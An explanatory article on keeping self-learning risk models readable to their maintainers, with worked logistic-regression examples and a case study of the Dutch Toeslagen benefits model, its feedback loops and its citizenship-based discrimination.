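# Keeping self-learning risk models open to oversight by their developers

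## What a self-learning risk model is and what its maintainers need to see

A risk model gives each case a score for the chance of a bad outcome, such as fraud, default or illness. Banks use risk models to help decide on loans, hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse, and benefit agencies to choose which claims an official should check. In most of these models, a computer derives the scoring rule from past cases with recorded outcomes. A self-learning risk model keeps updating its weights, thresholds or structure after deployment as new outcomes arrive, either on a schedule or continuously.

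A model's maintainers are the developers responsible for updating, monitoring and repairing it. Because a self-learning model keeps changing, they may have to answer in June for a rule that differs from the one they tested in January. If a claimant asks in June why an official picked out her claim, the version of the model used in February, when the official did so, may no longer exist.

### From features to a score, and from a score to an action

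A risk model works on features, which are recorded facts about a case, such as a household's income or the number of times it has moved. Many models combine features in a simple way. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the case and converts the total into a probability. France's family benefit offices, the Caf, use it to choose files for checking. The Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a model with 17 features. The estimated risk goes up if the household receives the in-work benefit or has a child who is a student, and it goes down if income exceeds one and a half times the minimum wage. The Caf chose logistic regression so that people could read the model, and published the weights.

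In nine months of fieldwork for *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) found that lenders in Nairobi work in much the same way. A data scientist at a large bank told them it normally uses logistic regression with "binning", which means dividing a feature such as income into bands and giving each band its own weight. Practitioners usually aimed for fewer than 20 features, and one dismissed companies' boasts of using thousands as a "PR exercise".

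Suppose a benefit agency has a model that uses three yes-or-no features to estimate the chance that a claim is incorrect. Its weights are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it does not. On this scale, separate contributions add up. Every claim starts at −3.0, and the model adds 0.8 if the claim is new, 1.2 if there were several address changes and 0.5 if income changed recently. A new claim with several address changes and no recent income change therefore has a total of −3.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 = −1.0. The model converts this total to a probability using 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), which gives a score of 0.27. A claim with none of the three features scores 0.05.

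The invented agency has set a threshold of 0.20, and an official checks every claim that scores at least that much, including this one at 0.27. Someone at the agency has to choose the threshold, because the data alone can't determine it. A lower threshold catches more incorrect claims but also puts more honest claimants through a check, so that person has to decide how many more honest claimants it is acceptable to check in order to catch one more incorrect claim.

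Real agencies put more steps between the score and the decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for new claimants. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model outputs the probability that an advance is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee who decides whether to pay. The employee sees no score and does not learn that the model made the referral. To guard against human bias, DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly selected requests. This group also provides a baseline for measuring the model's performance. By the department's own figures for 2024/25, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

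### Where the weights come from

The model learns its weights from labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases, such as "claim incorrect". During training, a program tries out weights on these cases and calculates a penalty for each score *p*. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the claim turned out to be incorrect and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was correct. A score of 0.27 therefore gives a penalty of 1.31 for an incorrect claim and 0.31 for a correct one. The program adjusts the weights to make the total penalty over all the past cases as small as it can.

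A model learns to predict whatever its label records, and somebody has to choose that label. In the French model, a file counts as positive if it contains an overpayment of at least €600 that lasted at least six months. Underpayments do not count, although money owed to claimants makes up a quarter of the amount that checks correct. Caf kept the €600 threshold from its 2018 model while inflation pushed benefits up, so the label now includes overpayments that are smaller in real terms.

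A lender that has not yet launched has no repayment records, so its model has no labels to learn from. Kenyan lenders therefore began with scorecards built on what one consultant called "expert guesswork". Moonshot, a start-up in the study by Mwesigwa and colleagues, assumed in its first model that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts were sure to repay small loans. It recovered only about 20% of what it lent, and found that people with high cash flow did not much mind the penalties.

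Labels also take work to produce. An agency learns whether a claim was incorrect only if an official checks it. If officials mostly check the claims that the model flags, the next version is trained on a sample chosen by the last one. This feedback loop is central to the history of the Dutch national benefits model. Caf avoids it by training on checks of randomly chosen households. Its sample of 12,000 files, 18% of them positive, came from an annual survey.

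### Why maintainers update a model

The model's weights reflect the period its labels came from. Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in how their features relate to the outcome. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of drift in medicine into changes in technology, population and behaviour. The same categories work for finance and benefits.

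In France, the authorities began to prefill claimants' quarterly income declarations with figures from employers, across the whole country from March 2025. This should eliminate many of the mistakes that the old model had learned to predict. Caf therefore built a second model for the period after the reform, with a new feature for claimants who correct the prefilled figures. Caf's ethics committee heard in October 2025 that a household which corrects its income downwards by €150 in at least two declarations is 2.9 times as likely to be in the target group. The two models run side by side until March 2027, each weighted by the share of the checked period that it covers.

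The pandemic is an extreme example of a change in population. The University of Michigan Hospital used a commercial model that raised an alarm when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis. In April 2020 the hospital's patients changed suddenly, and fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis in the way it had. The hospital switched the model off because of its false alarms.

People can change their behaviour in response to the model. Customers at one Kenyan bank worked out that using their accounts often would raise their credit limits, so they used them more. Account activity then became a weaker predictor of repayment. The bank added other features that cap how far activity alone can raise a limit.

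Some drift can be corrected without training a new model. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models had not ranked borrowers by risk very well before, and they still ranked them about as well, but their probabilities were now too low. Adding the same constant to every log-odds total removed between 64% and 93% of the error in the probabilities. In the invented benefit model, this would mean changing only the −3.0.

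Such a change is a recalibration. It moves every score in the same direction and keeps the cases in the same order, whereas retraining can change every weight and reorder the cases. Retraining would have gained LendingClub little, because models trained on 2016 loans ranked the 2016 borrowers only slightly better than the old ones did. These results call for caution because the researchers computed their constant from the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had in time, and because the dataset contains only loans whose outcome was already settled. It therefore cannot show whether borrowers had really become riskier or whether the later loans in it were an unusual selection. The maintainer of a real model would have to decide what to do under the same uncertainty.

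### Three updating regimes

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) distinguishes conventional, dynamic and continuous model updating, and draws on *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* by Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021).

Under conventional updating, maintainers revise the model occasionally, when someone notices a problem or when there is money for it, and nobody monitors it closely in between. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, went 13 years between its first and second versions. France's Caf chooses to update this way, freezing each model for several years to prevent feedback loops, but a frozen model can become outdated. Caf's previous model, built on data from October 2015 to March 2017, was used from late 2019 until a new one replaced it in January 2026. It did not account for a 2019 reform of the in-work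 benefit or a 2021 reform of housing aid. A model updated this way barely counts as self-learning, but its maintainers still have to explain how the new version differs from the old.

Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but developers still update the model in separate steps. DWP comes close to this with its advances model, which it retrains if performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) ended in a decision to retrain. The Kenyan bank that uses logistic regressions has at least 25 models and updates the ones for existing customers every month.

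Continuous updating combines monitoring and updating in one ongoing process. Each new outcome shifts the model's weights a little, and the method may gradually give older data less influence. This gives the quickest response to drift, and Jenkins and colleagues argue that medicine should move towards it, but they acknowledge two difficulties. If a model changes with every patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient. Two people with identical features can also get different risk estimates because they were assessed on different days. In 2021 such models were rare in healthcare.

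Practice is often less orderly than any of these. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of retraining policies, describes teams that retrain every night, when a dashboard alarm goes off, or when someone happens to notice a problem. The outdated model keeps scoring cases until its replacement is ready.

### What an update can hide

Suppose now that the invented agency retrains its model on newer claims and gets a second version.

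| Log-odds | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| Claim is new | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Several address changes | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Income changed recently | +0.5 | +1.1 |

The new claimant with several address changes and no recent income change now has a total of −1.6 and a score of 0.17. Her details haven't changed, but her score has fallen below the threshold of 0.20, so no official checks her claim. The score of a new claimant with a steady address and a recent change of income rises above the threshold, from 0.15 to 0.25. The later scores are not necessarily better. As Hatherley points out, new training data can sometimes make a model less accurate, and an update that helps on average can still do worse on a particular case.

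Both versions are interpretable, meaning a person can follow the model's own working without a second model to explain it. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of claim, so a maintainer could write every possible score on an index card. Interpretability depends on size as well as method, because a logistic regression with five thousand features is still a sum but has too many terms for a person to follow.

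For models that people cannot read, developers often use post-hoc explanations. A separate program changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes and lists the features that seemed to matter most. The result only approximates how the model works, and it can mislead. Hatherley cites experiments in which such methods produced plausible-looking explanations for untrained models. A post-hoc explanation can still be a useful clue, but it is weak evidence that the model works as described.

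A model can be opaque in at least three ways. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the model's parameters came out of its training data. Large neural networks have it, partly because even the order in which they receive the data can affect the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the model gives output *y* for input *x*, typically because it has too many parameters for anyone to follow. Hatherley adds update opacity, which means that experts cannot say why the current version gives *y* for *x* when an earlier version gave *z* for the same *x*. Because update opacity always concerns at least two versions, no explanation of the current version alone removes it.

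### Four questions for a maintainer

Maintainers need to see what the model does now. This is easy for the invented agency, because anyone can work out any score from the right-hand column of the table, but for a large model it may be the hardest thing to find out.

Maintainers also need to know what the last update changed, and a list of new weights will not always show this. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) also counts changes to thresholds, data pipelines and feature processing as updates, any of which can alter a result while the weights stay the same. If the agency had kept version 1 and raised its threshold to 0.30, the new claimant would also have escaped a check, but comparing the weights would have shown no change.

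Maintainers also need to know why the model changed. The table shows that the weight for address changes fell from 1.2 to 0.6, but not whether people who move house had begun to make fewer mistakes, officials had begun to record mistakes differently, or a software fault had started to miscount addresses. A real fall in mistakes would be a good reason to accept version 2, while a software fault would be a good reason to withdraw it. To tell these causes apart, a maintainer needs the training data, the labels and a note of what else happened between the two versions. Ferrario and Hatherley describe cases where nobody kept this information, another department holds it, or it is too technical or too long for the person who needs it.

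Finally, the maintainer needs to be able to rebuild a past decision. This takes the model version that was running on the day, the threshold then in force and the features as they stood at the time. The Dutch national benefits model did not allow this. In the invented agency, a maintainer who kept only version 2 could tell the new claimant that her claim scores 0.17 and needs no check, but could not show her why an official had checked it if that happened under version 1.

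## The Dutch benefits model: learning from its own selections

Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, could not reconstruct its own past decisions. From April 2013 to November 2019 it used a self-learning model, which officials called the risk classification model, to choose which claims for rent and childcare benefits its staff should check by hand. The model became notorious through the childcare benefits scandal, in which Toeslagen wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The model was only one part of the scandal. Toeslagen also found parents to investigate in other ways, for instance by investigating a childcare agency and then the families who used it.

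In October 2021 a member of parliament asked the government to publish the model. The state secretary responsible for benefits replied on 26 November that she could not easily turn an IT application into readable documents (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Instead, she described how the model worked and attached more than seventy papers. She could not promise that the set was complete, because most of the papers had never reached a central archive.

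### The monthly run

Toeslagen paid benefits monthly. Before each payment, its main computer system prepared a draft decision on every claim, and staff loaded the drafts into the model along with extra data, such as the number of people registered at the claimant's address. The model scored claims for each of the two benefits separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

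Toeslagen then checked claims from the top of the ranking down until it ran out of staff, so the same score could lead to a check one month but not the next. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), contains two accounts of how many claims were selected. An employee told the authority that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring claims, while Toeslagen said that it checked, in principle, every claim scoring above 0.8 and then added the highest scores below that. Later counts give about 26,000 childcare checks between 2014 and 2019, or more than 360 a month, so 100 cannot have been the usual monthly number.

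A high score did not always lead to a check. Toeslagen left out claims in which nothing had changed, claims it had checked recently and claims already under objection. The rest went to caseworkers, who saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They tested each claim against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. In the meantime, a new claimant received nothing, sometimes for several months, and an existing claimant kept receiving the old amount without the increase she had asked for.

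Hiding the score from caseworkers can stop them from assuming the worst, which is why Britain's DWP does it too. But it also meant that Toeslagen's caseworkers could not tell the data analysts when an indicator (Toeslagen's word for a feature) was picking out the wrong claims. In 2022 Toeslagen concluded that the two groups should have exchanged information regularly.

### How the model learned

Toeslagen built the model in 2013 from examples of correct and incorrect claims, most of which its staff had already checked by hand. As the model ran, staff added claims that it had selected and caseworkers had then decided. A second letter titled *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), dated 8 December, mentions two further sources. Some of the original examples came from the forerunner of a register of fraud signals. Later examples included claims by people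 on a watch list. A fraud team added people to this list by hand, and every claim from someone on it went to a caseworker.

The analysts chose which indicators to offer the model. The training program then determined which of them helped to separate correct from incorrect claims, how much weight each should have and where its cut-offs should be. It might find, for example, that errors were more common when the family lived more than 10 kilometres from the childcare centre. The analysts eventually dropped indicators that stopped helping. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, published with the official analysis, lists 42 indicators for childcare benefit between 2014 and 2019, only 11 of which were in use in all six years.

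Each training run produced a scorecard, which assigned points to the values of each indicator. The program scored a claim by adding up its points. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards for childcare benefit: four from 2016, one from August 2017, two from 2018 and one from April 2019. The state secretary said the model was in constant development and that its values could differ from month to month. If the eight scorecards are all the versions from that period, the childcare model changed in separate steps, about once every five months. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, a risk assessment that Toeslagen adopted in March 2021, also suggests that the model changed less often than the state secretary described. It treats the model as a regression model and notes that such models need frequent retraining on current cases, which did not always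 happen.

The examples had a more serious weakness, because a claim was labelled incorrect if a caseworker had decided it was. Until October 2019 caseworkers applied the law so strictly that they could reject a whole childcare claim because a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. They also wrongly cut benefits when claimants sent no documents or Toeslagen failed to record documents properly. Toeslagen reviewed a sample of files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Among the 600 childcare files the model had selected, 67 claimants had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them had at least partly succeeded. The sample was not designed to estimate an overall error rate, and most people never object. Still, some of the labels were wrong, and a model trained on them would partly learn to predict who has trouble with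 paperwork.

### Whom the model selected

In April 2022 the government published *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compares everyone who received the benefit with the people whom caseworkers checked after the model selected them. It counts about 92,000 checks of about 79,000 people from 2014 to 2019, and about 66,000 of those checks concerned rent benefit. A later count was slightly higher, at almost 93,000 claims and more than 80,000 people.

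| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all | Rent: selected | Rent: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average income (claimant's for childcare, household's for rent) | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Median age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

Only 23% of the selected childcare claimants had a partner, against 86% of all claimants. One of the more technical rent indicators recorded whether the stated rent was divisible by ten, on the theory that a round figure had probably not come from a lease. The selected rent claims had such round figures in 42% of cases, against 6% for all rent claims.

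The last row of the table covers an indicator that had gone unnoticed, the time since a person's citizen service number was activated. Everyone registered in the Netherlands has such a number. According to the risk assessment, the indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. A new number is therefore a sign of recent immigration, even if the model has no data on nationality. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a new state secretary acknowledged the link with nationality and admitted that the earlier letters had not drawn attention to it.

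These differences do not show how many of the selections were mistaken. The analysis attributes them partly to the fact that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so have the most to repay if something is wrong. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the checks, but this does not establish that the model was accurate. The caseworkers were applying the strict rules of the time, and the official studies give no figure for what they would have found in claims chosen at random.

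### What nobody could recover

The analysis leaves out 2013 because too little information survived from the model's first year. For 2014, civil servants found the work orders that sent claims to caseworkers but could not retrieve the claims' indicator values from the archive, so the averages in the table begin in 2015. Toeslagen told the data protection authority that the model had used citizenship as an indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm this only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier training runs.

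In December 2021 the state secretary promised that the analysis would show which indicators played a role in the selections and whether their influence was large or small. The published analysis found that nobody could isolate the influence of a single indicator. The indicators and their weights had changed too often, and the model weighed the indicators in combination. For example, two people registered at an address might be a parent and child, which is normal for a childcare claim, or two adults without a child, which is not. The number of registrations therefore meant little without the number of children. A claimant's chance of selection also depended on everyone else's scores.

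How far this is true depends on what one wants to know. Anyone with the scorecard for May 2018, for example, can read off how lacking Dutch citizenship changed the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published that line of the scorecard: one value of the indicator, together with missing and unknown values, added 8 points, and the other subtracted 1. The extract does not explain the coding, but all the official accounts agree that lacking citizenship raised the score, so the 8 points presumably went to non-citizens. The difference was 9 points, whatever the claimant's other characteristics.

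The effect on a score between 0 and 1 is less simple, because the same number of points can move two claims by different amounts. In the first version of the invented agency's model, being new adds 0.8 to the log-odds of any claim. This raises the score from 0.05 to 0.10 for a claim with neither of the other two features, and from 0.21 to 0.38 for a claim with both. A maintainer who has the weights can calculate the effect for any claim. If the Dutch model also contained terms for combinations of indicators, these would need their own entries on the scorecard, and the calculation would be longer but still possible.

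To find out whether a particular woman would have escaped a check if she had been Dutch, the maintainer would have to change her citizenship in the data, rerun that month's version of the model on all the claims and see whether she still ranked high enough for the available staff to check her. The maintainer would have to retrain the model to learn what it would have been like if the analysts had never offered it citizenship as a variable, since the other weights would change to compensate. The state secretary was right that nobody can read this second effect from a list of weights. But a computer can do both calculations if someone has kept the model versions, the monthly data and the training examples.

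So the government's statement is true of the model only in the narrow sense that an indicator has no single effect across all versions of a model that changes. Most of the difficulty came from the records Toeslagen had failed to keep. Even the surviving papers would have allowed a partial answer for childcare benefit, because six of the eight scorecards date from before citizenship was removed in October 2018, and their points could have been set out side by side.

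The government also stressed that lacking Dutch citizenship could never by itself lead to selection. It could still have decided many cases, because any extra points are enough to select a claimant just below the cut-off. According to the analysis, a selected person would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if one characteristic had been different, since the selected group stood out on many indicators. But this inference is based on group averages, which don't show how the people who only just made the list scored.

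### Selective labels and feedback loops

An agency sees outcomes only for the cases it checks, a problem that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The harm from the resulting feedback loop depends partly on how the agency treats unchecked cases.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, A and B, in each of which 10% of claims are incorrect. The agency checks 300 people in group A and 100 in group B, chosen at random within each group, and finds 30 errors in A and 10 in B. If it treats every unchecked claim as correct, it calculates an error rate of 3% for A and 1% for B, so A looks three times as risky. If it uses only the checked claims, it calculates 10% for both groups (30 out of 300 and 10 out of 100).

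The first method can perpetuate an initial mistake. If the agency sends each new check to A or B in proportion to the errors it has found there so far, starting from 30 and 10, the next check goes to A with a probability of 75%. When a check next uncovers an error, A's share of all errors found becomes 31/41 with a probability of 75% and 30/41 with a probability of 25%, which again averages exactly 75%. On average, then, the agency never corrects its initial mistake, however many claims it checks.

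If the groups differ even slightly, with 11% of claims incorrect in A and 10% in B, A's share of the checks gradually approaches 100%. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved results of this kind for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They also showed that crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the police go, weaken the loop but do not remove it. Their remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more often the police visit the district. The agency can do the same with its two groups of claimants. It found 30 errors by checking 30% of A and 10 errors by checking 10% of B, so it divides 30 by 0.3 and 10 by 0.1 and estimates 100 errors in each group.

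Toeslagen did not use the first method. Its examples were claims that caseworkers had checked and found correct or incorrect, so the number of checks in a group did not by itself make the group look risky. The theorem about runaway patrols therefore does not directly apply. However, Toeslagen mostly checked the claims with the highest scores rather than a random sample within each group, which creates a different problem. If the model wrongly gives some kind of claim a high score, caseworkers check many such claims, find them correct, and the next version lowers the score. But if it wrongly gives another kind a low score, nobody checks those claims and the mistake can last indefinitely. Similarly, a gambler who always plays the slot machine with the best record so far may never return to a better machine that began with a losing streak.

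Reweighting cannot fix this, because it would mean dividing by a checking probability of zero. The agency has to give every claim some chance of being checked. Suppose it has 2,000 claims and checks the 400 with the highest scores, plus a random 80 (5%) of the other 1,600. If 6 of those 80 are incorrect, the agency can estimate that its score-based checks miss about 120 errors, since each sampled claim represents 20. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of nearly 50. The sample is also too small to give a useful estimate for small groups. If 4% of claimants are non-citizens, as in Dutch childcare benefit, the 80 will include only about three, so the agency would have to draw a separate, proportionally larger sample from that group.

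Random checks put honest people through an investigation, which under Toeslagen's rules could delay a family's money for months. France's Caf accepts this drawback and trains its model entirely on randomly chosen households. It is unclear how much Toeslagen used random checks. In its November letter, the Ministerie van Financiën wrote that staff had also assessed randomly selected claims over the years. But in the risk assessment, it warned of selection bias because Toeslagen investigated only high scores and had no capacity to look for errors among the low ones. Both may be true if random checks were few or had stopped by the time of the assessment. The assessment proposed random samples that would include lower scores. The 2022 analysis, which came long after Toeslagen had stopped using the model, recommended random samples or control groups for any future model.

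### Did the loop make discrimination worse?

Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model created a discriminatory loop. The report describes a system that scored a claim higher the more it resembled claims already judged inaccurate, and that raised the score of anyone without Dutch citizenship. In Amnesty's view, this reinforced existing inequalities, and the model's ability to change itself made it harder to hold anyone responsible. Amnesty wants governments to ban the use of self-learning systems in such decisions.

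According to the Ministerie van Financiën, however, the citizenship indicator lost influence year by year as the model received more examples of correct claims by non-citizens. Better explanations on the website, some in other languages, may also have reduced mistakes. Analysts had included the indicator in 2013 because a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names, and because staff had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. They removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

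The data protection authority found the use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory, and that ruling holds whichever account is right. Entitlement depends partly on whether a foreigner lives lawfully in the Netherlands, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used the much cruder distinction between citizens and everyone else. Amnesty likewise argues that selecting people partly by nationality without an objective reason is discrimination, even if no caseworker intended it. The scorecard of May 2018 shows that the model still used citizenship five years after its introduction.

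The evidence is mixed on whether the learning made things worse. The government's mechanism is plausible, because a learning model can lower a high score when checks keep finding nothing wrong. The removal of the indicator also counts against the simplest version of Amnesty's claim, in which the weight of citizenship would have kept growing. But the 9-point difference in May 2018 came only five months before the removal, and nobody can tell whether 9 points was a lot without the rest of the scorecard.

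Citizenship may also have lost weight because other indicators made it redundant, a possibility the state secretary noted for new indicators in general. If income, family situation or the age of the citizen number came to carry the same information, the weight of citizenship would fall while non-citizens went on receiving high scores. Evidence from 2019 fits this explanation. For an advisory committee, Toeslagen examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, after the model had stopped using citizenship. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that 21.2% of those claimants did not have Dutch nationality, against 4.5% of the others, almost the same gap as in the average for all the years.

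That gap could reflect a real difference in errors, substitute indicators, biased labels or some mixture of these. Past checks also fed back into the model through outstanding debts to the tax authority, which were among the indicators every year and could result from an earlier correction. A wrongly corrected claimant might therefore look riskier the next time she applied, even if the weights had not changed. Settling the matter would require the weights from every version and the error rates of randomly checked citizens and non-citizens, with errors judged by fair rules. The published inquiries contain neither. They establish that the model discriminated, but they do not prove that its learning increased the discrimination or that the model corrected itself, as the government claimed.

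### What happened after selection

Selection mattered because caseworkers then handled the selected files manually, and Toeslagen later investigated whether they had treated the model's selections more harshly than others. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, staff who had never handled the model's cases examined 2,400 files, half from the model and half from two other forms of supervision. Two outside professors reviewed the design and the results.

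The study found no sign of harsher treatment. Caseworkers telephoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the 1,200 files selected by the model and in 83 of those in the comparison group. Within a year of the check, 28 people selected by the model and 34 in the comparison group had an entry in the fraud register. The clearest difference was to the disadvantage of the model's group. Caseworkers flagged the claimant for manual review of every later change in 233 of its 600 childcare files, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group. For rent benefit the figures were 214 and 90.

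The rent comparison was unsuitable because those claimants had often just been through another check. Caseworkers had sent a letter asking for information in 12 of the 600 comparison files and in 423 of the model's. The childcare comparison is better, but Toeslagen had selected those claimants because they received large benefits and treated them under the same strict rules, so equal treatment may simply mean that both groups were treated harshly. The staff recorded which steps their colleagues had taken, but did not judge whether the decisions were right or whether the model should have selected anyone. The comparison also left out one of the most damaging labels, "intent or gross negligence", which could disqualify a claimant from a personal repayment plan. Toeslagen applied it after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections, or 12%, but had no figure for the comparison group.

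The scores were also used for purposes other than the checks. In December 2021 the state secretary wrote that investigations into organised fraud did not use the model, but her successor had to correct this in April 2022. A screening team had added the scores to its assessments of suspected abuse, and Toeslagen had used them to select addresses for joint inspections and in its own inquiries connected with terrorist financing. For some of these purposes, Toeslagen kept using scores from the model's last run, in late 2019, until July 2020. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with joint inspection projects had not directly caused Toeslagen to correct or stop benefits.

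A parliamentary committee of inquiry was more severe in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"). It called the technical system inadequate and found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any statistical correction for bias. It also found violations of the rights to equal treatment and privacy, and objected to the spread of unlawfully processed data and scores. It said the government had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. This last criticism stems from the labels the model learned from, which marked claims that caseworkers had found incorrect for any reason. The labels did not distinguish fraud, such as a forged contract, from a mistake, such as a missing signature.

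### A successor with fixed rules

When Toeslagen began developing a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse the old examples. The new model selects a claim for possible review if it meets at least one indicator on a list that staff drew up from experience, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. It has no variable weights and derives no cut-offs from past cases. The caseworker knows why the claim was selected and tells the claimant. Toeslagen tested the model on 500 rent claims in 2021. In 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit, which was not yet in regular use.

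Fixed rules stop past selections from changing the model unnoticed, and a maintainer can compare two versions by reading two lists. But the listed indicators may be unfair or no longer useful. Staff experience was also one reason for including citizenship in 2013. A model that does not learn will keep a bad indicator until somebody tests and removes it.

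## Model designs that stay readable while they learn

Toeslagen made its new model readable by giving up self-learning. A model can also keep learning and stay readable if each update changes only parts that a person can look up and compare. Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022) argue in *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning* that a readable model must be simple at every moment, and that people must also be able to understand each change to it, such as why the program added a question to a decision tree on a particular day.

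### Logistic regression, one case at a time

The invented agency's model is a logistic regression, and so are the scorecards with banded features that, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), still dominate much of regulated lending. To make such a model learn continuously, the maintainer corrects the weights after every checked claim:

new weight = old weight + η × (y − p) × x

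Here y is 1 if the claim was incorrect and 0 if it was correct, p is the score, and x is the feature's value. The learning rate η sets the step size. The correction moves the weights in the direction that reduces the penalty for this claim fastest.

Version 1 gave the new claimant with several address changes a score of 0.27. Suppose an official finds her claim correct and η is 0.1. The starting value and the two weights that applied to her each fall by 0.027, to −3.027, 0.773 and 1.173. The weight for a recent income change stays the same because her x for that feature is 0. An identical claim would now score 0.25. If her claim had been incorrect, the three numbers would each have risen by 0.073 and the score would have risen to 0.31.

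Anyone can follow one such step, but after ten thousand claims each weight is the sum of thousands of small corrections, each of which depended on the weights at the time. To explain why a weight has moved since January, the maintainer needs the claims in the order they arrived. Some online methods are designed to work without stored past data. *Online Distributional Regression* (2024) presents an algorithm that can discard every observation once it has updated the coefficients. Discarding them saves storage, but then nobody can rerun the learning to find out what caused a change.

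Updating a model in batches makes its history of changes much shorter. In experiments on fraud detection with late-arriving labels, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) found that interpretable models predicted better when updated in batches than when updated after every case. The batch-updated models' weights also changed less often, so people could track them more easily.

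A scorecard becomes hard to read when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose the agency adds a feature for claimants who have had several landlords, which is nearly always true of people with several address changes. Two successive versions might have these weights:

| Log-odds | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Several address changes | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Several landlords | +0.1 | +1.6 |

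A claimant with both features gets +1.3 either way, so almost all scores stay the same. But a maintainer who looked only at the first row would conclude that moving house had become a sign of a correct claim. The data determine the sum of the two weights quite precisely but contain very little evidence about how to divide it, because only the few claimants with just one of the features provide any. A handful of new outcomes among those claimants can change both weights substantially, and their scores change too. Someone with several address changes, one landlord and neither of the other features drops from a score of 0.14 to 0.04.

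In linear regression, a correlation of r between two features multiplies the variance of each feature's weight by 1 / (1 − r²), which is about 10 at r = 0.95 and 50 at r = 0.99. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way.

The maintainer can drop one of the features, merge them, or add the squares of the weights to the penalty that training tries to reduce. Splitting 1.3 into two weights of 0.65 gives squares that add up to 0.85, against 1.45 for the earlier version and 2.65 for the later one. The extra penalty therefore pulls similar features towards equal weights and reduces the swings. It also shrinks all the weights a little, including accurate ones.

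### Additive models and their curves

An additive model replaces the single weight for a feature with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

β₀ is the starting value, and each f gives the contribution of one feature or one pair of features. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) calls each f a shape function. A curve for income might fall steeply up to the minimum wage and then level off. A person can read a single-feature curve from an ordinary graph and a pair from a heatmap. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) plots how a measure of blood oxygenation affects the estimated risk of death in intensive care.

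The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves by boosting, which means adding up many small decision trees. It divides each feature into bands and starts with every curve flat at zero. Taking one feature at a time, it fits a small tree to the current model's remaining errors and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. After the last feature, it returns to the first. It fits pairs of features only after the single features, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains. Because each tree uses only one feature or one pair, all the trees for a feature add up to one stepped curve. The EBM runs this whole process on several subsamples of the data and averages the curves, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025).

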